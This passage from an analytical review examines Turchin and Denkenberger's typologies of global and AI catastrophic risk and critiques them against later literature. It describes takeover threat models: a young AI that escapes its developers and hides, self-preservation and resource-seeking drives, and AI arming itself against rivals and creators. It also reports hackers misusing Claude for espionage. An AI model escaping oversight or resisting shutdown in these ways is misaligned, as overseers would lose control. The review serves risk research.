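Turchin himself preferred to begin with public awareness, international cooperation and decentralised monitoring. A democratic "super UN" might follow, helped by a narrow AI that watches for global risks. He thought every version of Plan A would lead to nearly the same result, a global control system that combines AI and surveillance. He acknowledged that the plan "has no agent", because it describes what humanity as a whole could do and humanity isn't united. He announced another version of the map on 24 December 2018, together with the article.

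### A colour for each risk

After calling his own probabilities arbitrary, Turchin looked for a replacement. He and Denkenberger published their colour scale in the journal *Futures* on 10 January 2018. It has six levels, each matched to a level of action that two other researchers, Tonn and Steifel, had proposed. The scale's percentages are chances of human extinction in the next 100 years.

| Colour | Probability | Matching action | Example |
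|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A crisis about to become a world war |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
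| White | Below 0.00001% | Nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |

Turchin and Denkenberger preferred colours to precise probabilities for several reasons. An event that can happen only once has no frequency to measure, and there is little other data on new technologies. A precise figure, such as the 19% chance of extinction this century from a 2008 survey of experts, is therefore more precise than the evidence justifies. A probability also leaves out how urgent a danger is, whether anyone can prevent it and how it might set off others. Wide probability bands show this uncertainty better, and a colour can be adjusted for these other factors.

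They also argued that the right response often doesn't depend on the exact probability. In their example, an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth would call for nearly the same preparations as one with a 25% chance. The point is reasonable, but the example is poorly chosen, because their own scale rates 5% as orange and 25% as red.

AI is the hardest case. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, a forum post about the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe but that the necessary level of prevention is known. This looks circular, because we need at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is to know that AI deserves a red response and not a yellow one. The red response is also an odd match, since it is hard to see what population control would do about AI.

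The paper isn't quite consistent about AI either. It colours non-aligned AI red, which means a probability of at least 10%, but a second chart, which also accounts for the size of the disaster, puts it at 1–10%. Perhaps they moved it up a colour because they expected it to destroy all life on Earth and not only humanity. Better evidence for red came later, in a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad.

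That survey appears in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature. ÓhÉigeartaigh doesn't treat such figures as measurements, and says that even careful estimates in this field contain some guesswork. The colour scale makes it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, though it doesn't remove the guesswork.

### Are lists of threats the right tool?

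Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise Bostrom and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but much of their criticism applies to Turchin's maps. Cremer and Kemp object to studying extinction one hazard at a time. They point out that in fields such as disaster research, a risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how people respond. A researcher looking for the single hazard that could kill everyone will tend to favour speculative ones, because nobody has the data to rule them out.

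This is a fair criticism of the typology. It gives each danger its own cell and doesn't show how one might lead to another, although Turchin had written a book about such interactions. Geoengineering is a good example of what this leaves out. The 2017 prevention map lists it as a remedy, among the "active shields". Cremer and Kemp describe how it could become a threat. If people were cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere and a nuclear war stopped this, temperatures would rise sharply just when the survivors were least able to cope. Geoengineering therefore belongs on both maps, since whether it helps or harms depends on what else happens.

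Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that nobody can really stop a technology from arriving. This is only partly true of Turchin. He builds his timeline on Kurzweil's curve and lists giving up dangerous science as a bad plan, but he includes international bans and the freezing of dangerous projects under Plan A. He also considers the danger of the remedies, which Cremer and Kemp call "response risk". The 2015 map had red boxes for the risks that Plan A1 would create. He still recommends worldwide surveillance, and Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

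ÓhÉigeartaigh's review suggests that far fewer than 100 of the typology's items could each kill everyone by itself. He knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could do it. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could, and nuclear war seems unlikely to do so directly. He links extinction most directly to loss of control over a highly capable AI, so he broadly agrees with Turchin and Denkenberger about which danger to rank highest. Their example for yellow was the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, which they thought had nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence suggests that it didn't.

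ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks some of these dangers matter more in combination, though he thinks total extinction would be very hard to cause even then. He also describes other ways of sorting them. Avin and colleagues classify catastrophes by the critical systems they damage, how the harm spreads and why prevention fails. This would group some dangers that a typology based on causes separates. A large eruption, an asteroid and a nuclear war, for example, could all ruin harvests around the world, and Denkenberger's work on emergency food would help with any of them.

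## How could AI destroy humanity, according to Turchin and Denkenberger?

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue that AI could destroy humanity at almost any stage of its development. They expect the danger to peak between the appearance of the first self-improving AI and the point when one AI, or a group of AIs, gains power over the world. They count only disasters that would kill everyone or end civilisation.

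### From the map to the paper

The paper grew out of the map of AI failures that Turchin showed to LessWrong's Moscow group in June 2015 and then posted online as *A Map*. He took most of the ideas from Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and two blogs, and added some of his own. He divided the failures into three stages: before an AI starts to improve itself, during its takeoff from about human level to superintelligence, and after it has taken over the world. The 2018 paper's abstract lists the same stages in nearly the same words.

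In 2015 Turchin thought extinction at the first stage unlikely, but by 2018 he and Denkenberger were devoting a long section to narrow AI and worrying that other researchers neglected it. They also added a second axis for who or what causes the disaster.

The resulting grid has eight rows for levels of AI power. The lowest two are the narrow AI of 2018 and "robotic brains", such as those in military drones and home robots. The next four cover "young AI", Turchin and Denkenberger's term for a self-improving AI slightly above human level that people can still stop. These rows are human-level AI, an AI that turns on its creators, one that has turned but is still confined, and one that has escaped and is hiding. The top two are the singleton, a single AI that controls the world, and "galactic AI", which has spread through space.

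Ten columns show who or what is responsible. Three cover people who make mistakes, who want to cause harm, or who knowingly take a risk for profit or fame. Four cover the AI, which may have bugs, ignore human values, misunderstand them, or serve malevolent people. One covers interactions between several agents, such as an arms race. The last two cover AI that only answers questions or works as a tool, and disasters that happen because nobody built an AI that could prevent them.

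The row is meant to show how much time there is to prepare, and the column whom to watch or restrain. This is sensible, but even simple accidents are hard to place. Turchin and Denkenberger use the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 as an example of human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, but they later name the software's poor recognition of pedestrians as the thing to fix.

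Only 26 of the grid's 80 cells are filled. Turchin and Denkenberger don't explain whether an empty cell means that a disaster is impossible or that nobody has explored it, so the grid is hard to use for finding new risks. Oddly, young AI, the stage they fear most, has six entries in 40 cells, while narrow AI has 12 in 20. Some disasters in the text have no cell at all, such as an AI that enslaves people while it still needs them. A cold war between two AIs is in the singleton row, although a singleton by definition has no rival.

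### Three ways to die

At the level of narrow AI, Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a computer virus that uses some AI to adapt to many kinds of machine and to trick people into installing it. They don't think a virus that attacked one kind of system could cause extinction. That would take many such viruses at once, or one designed to do as much damage as possible that reached nearly every computer. Even then, people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, unless the attack came too suddenly. Research on aligning AI with human values wouldn't help much, because the virus would be doing what its makers wanted.

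In Turchin and Denkenberger's main scenario, a young AI has escaped from its developers and is hiding while it improves itself. The developers are hunting for it, and other teams will soon have AIs too. It has no time to look for an elegant plan and can't yet build advanced technology, so it might cause a catastrophe by crude means to stop rival AIs from appearing. They think a more capable AI could probably take over the world without killing anyone.

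Turchin and Denkenberger take one example of a mature AI's failure from Yudkowsky. People build an AI to make them happy and tell it to measure its success by counting smiles. Once it controls the world, it covers the universe with tiny printed smiles, and humanity dies because the AI's goal doesn't require living people.

### Why good and bad AIs might act alike

An AI that wants smiles and one that wants what is best for people would both fail if someone switched them off or a rival defeated them. Both therefore have reason to protect themselves, gather resources and stop competitors. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called such shared aims "basic AI drives" in 2008. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that these drives would dominate the behaviour of a young AI, because it is under threat and short of time. A good AI might choose a gentler route to power, but only if this didn't endanger its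 success.

They take the argument further in a book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. An AI whose goals cover the whole Earth has several possible enemies: its own creators, nation states, other teams that are close to building an AI, and other AIs. Even a benevolent AI would have to overcome them to protect everyone from dangerous AIs. It would therefore need weapons, which Turchin and Denkenberger define as anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation. Two friendly AIs might even arm themselves against each other, because either could fake the source code it shared to prove its good intentions.

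This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's final goals alone. But the argument works best for an AI that is willing to trade lives for a better outcome, and developers could try to build one that refuses to kill whatever the stakes. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that an AI that won't adopt military goals, at least temporarily, will lose to one that will, but this is a serious problem only if a rival is close behind.

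The chapter also weakens the premise that a young AI must fear its creators. An AI that cooperates with its owners doesn't have to hide while it improves itself, and they can help if it gets stuck. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore think it would develop faster than one that rebelled and would be more likely to win. They don't find this reassuring, because the owners most interested in helping an AI gain power would probably be military. Much of the danger would then come from what people told the AI to do.

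### How close would the race be?

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI. They assume that all of them would succeed at even intervals over two years, or about 7.3 days apart. A week may be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive lead, because it has to test each new version of itself. They conclude that several AIs would take off at once, with chaotic results.

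This depends heavily on the finishing times being evenly spread. For a difficult project, they are more likely to bunch in the middle, with a few teams well ahead and a few well behind. If the times follow a bell curve and two years still separate the first team from the last, teams in the middle finish less than four days apart, but the leader is ahead by about seven and a half weeks. Turchin and Denkenberger also count only about ten main players, and with ten teams the leader's expected head start is much longer.

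| Number of teams | Head start if evenly spread | Head start on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 52 days |
| 10 | 73 days | 128 days |

A lead of seven weeks still allows several simultaneous takeoffs if each lasts several months, but if a takeoff lasts only a few days or weeks, the first AI finishes before the second begins. Turchin and Denkenberger define a "hard" takeoff as one that takes weeks or months, so either result is possible under their definition.

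They weren't consistent about the gap either. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, a companion paper, they thought Google might be one or two years ahead of its competitors.

Their better argument for a close race is that the first launch may provoke other teams to launch before they are ready. Their examples are the telephone, for which two inventors filed patents within hours of each other, and the Soviet probe that raced Apollo 11 to the Moon. But these races happened to be close, whereas the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with the help of spies.

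### An AI that stops

Some of the strangest disasters in the paper happen because a mature AI stops working. By then it might be running critical infrastructure, people's brain implants and the defences against other AIs, which would all stop with it. Military drones might carry on unsupervised and start wars.

The cause could be an ordinary bug, which would be hard to find in a system that had rewritten itself many times. It could also be philosophical. An AI might realise that no fact about the world can prove any goal is worth pursuing, decide that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop. People can have the same thought, but Turchin argued in 2015 that pain, instinct and emotion keep them going. An AI able to edit its own goals could simplify them to nothing. Turchin got the idea of a philosophical cause from a Russian-language blogger who thought that every sufficiently complex AI halts,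 and that this might be why we see no aliens.

Turchin and Denkenberger connect this with the halting problem, and say that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. That claim is too strong, because Alan Turing proved only that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt. People can still work out the answer for many particular programs.

In their introduction, they call late-stage halting a "low-probability event" and give this as the reason the danger should fall once an AI rules the world. They hardly argue for it, beyond hoping that a superhuman AI would find a way to recover from most bugs, like a computer's safe mode. This wouldn't obviously help with a philosophical crisis, since the restarted AI might reach the same conclusion. In the military chapter, they call halting "rather plausible", but there they are discussing a young AI. Both judgements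 could be right, because an AI with rivals has to rewrite itself in a hurry, while one without rivals has time to test every change.

### A letter to the AI

Turchin also wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), which is addressed to an AI that its creators no longer control, and entered it for a prize in AI alignment. He reasoned that any AI trying to improve itself would read what people had written about AI, much of which describes how an AI could seize power. He wanted it to find reasons to spare humanity as well.

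The 2021 version contains about 40 arguments of five kinds. The first is that attacking people is risky and cooperating with them is useful. The second is that the AI may be living in a simulation that someone is using to test how it treats humans. The third is that if it ignores these points, it may run into philosophical problems that halt it. The fourth is that people and AIs can make a deal, in which people create the AI and it treats them kindly in return. The fifth is that humans are worth more alive than as raw material. Turchin calculates that housing everyone in space would take about ten tons of material per person, or 100 billion tons, and that the Earth weighs 60 billion times as much. Since killing everyone is irreversible and sparing them would take few resources, he argues, even a small chance that humans will prove useful should be enough reason to spare them.

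A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the main objection. The reader argued that Turchin obviously wants to survive and would call killing people a mistake whether or not it was true, so an AI should give his arguments little weight. Turchin replied that an AI should analyse arguments before discounting them, and that some of his arguments are promises, including one to ask any future friendly AI to simulate hostile AIs and see how they behave.

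Turchin is right about the arguments an AI can check for itself, such as the one about the weight of the Earth. His motives matter much more for the promises, because an AI has to judge whether people will ever build a friendly AI, whether that AI will agree to run the simulations, and whether he means what he says.

The physicist Stephen Holler had a different objection to the simulation argument. He told proto.life in *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) that an AI that knew humans were only code would have no compelling reason to spare them. But Turchin's argument works even if the humans aren't real, as long as someone outside the simulation is watching.

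A young AI also seems a poor audience for the letter, although Turchin wrote it mainly for one. He says a young AI would kill people chiefly because they might switch it off, which it would consider a billion times worse than going without their atoms, so the low value of those atoms hardly matters. In the companion paper, he and Denkenberger wrote that such messages would probably work only on a singleton. However, a young AI has little time to think of these arguments for itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin guessed that an AI 100 times above human level might need three days to do so, which is a long time in a race.

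An AI could have reasons to keep humans alive without having any reason to treat them well. Turchin suggests that an AI might use people to sort garbage, use their brains as computers or trade information about them with aliens. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a similar text from 2023, worried that arguments of this kind could reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of suffering. Turchin asks for "minimal benevolence", including freedom and no unbearable suffering, but the usefulness of humans gives an AI no reason to grant these.

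Turchin puts the chance that the message would make a dangerous AI safer at about 1%, and calls it a last line of defence. He was right that AIs would learn from text on the internet. But when a LessWrong reader prompted ChatGPT about the message about five years later, it instead described an article on how humans can be kind to future minds.

### The forecasts and the record

Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2017 survey, in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. About 10% of the researchers expected it as early as 2023, which was too soon. The 2061 date now looks late, since the date for even odds had moved up to 2047 when Katja Grace and colleagues repeated their survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

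Turchin's own extrapolation was more accurate. In the message, he expected AI that could understand simple language and the context of the outside world to arrive between 2022 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The paper's warnings about cyberattacks have also held up well. Turchin and Denkenberger thought narrow AI could become superhuman at writing phishing emails and finding software vulnerabilities. They imagined a program that reads someone's correspondence and then writes a message that fits into it, which a language model can now do easily. Google's Project Zero team reported in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) that an AI agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

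Attackers are using AI too. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described how hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, but the hackers got into only a few of their targets, and the model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore picked the right skills to worry about, but nothing so far resembles the global catastrophe they feared would follow.

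Such attacks also don't fit the grid well. Turchin and Denkenberger expected viruses with narrow AI inside, but these hackers used a general-purpose model. Such models are too general for the narrow rows, and they aren't escaped AIs fighting for survival. The nearest row is human-level AI, but its only two entries are robots that replace humans and simulated people without consciousness, and neither involves hacking. The text does have a short passage on "prosaic AI", researcher Paul Christiano's term for powerful AI built from existing methods, mainly neural networks. That passage describes the AI of 2026 better than anything in the grid.

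### Later classifications

Researchers have since classified AI disasters in simpler ways. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who built the AI: whether one group was accountable, whether it expected a large effect, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has four categories, most of which correspond roughly to columns in the 2018 grid.

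| Turchin and Denkenberger | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human terror | Weaponisation by criminals or states | Malicious use |
| Human error | Effects bigger or worse than expected | Organisational risks |
| Humans "rationally" take risks | Wilful indifference | AI race |
| Interaction of agents | Diffusion of responsibility | AI race |
| Non-aligned AI | No separate type | Rogue AIs |

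*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is closest in scope to the 2018 paper because it covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It classifies these events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI.

The advantage of yes-or-no questions over a grid is that every disaster must fall into some category and no category is left empty without explanation. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case isn't enough to make a classification useful. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do that.

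None of the three uses the AI's level of power as a main category. This makes them easier to apply to the AI of 2026, which is hard to place on a single scale. But they leave out the most interesting claim in the 2018 paper, that the same AI might be more dangerous when it is weak and threatened than when it is strong and secure.

Neither Critch and Russell nor Critch and Tsimerman cite Turchin and Denkenberger. Critch and Russell do cite a 2015 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which Turchin and Denkenberger describe as a coarser version of their grid. The similarities therefore probably come from shared sources, or from the limited range of people who could be to blame.
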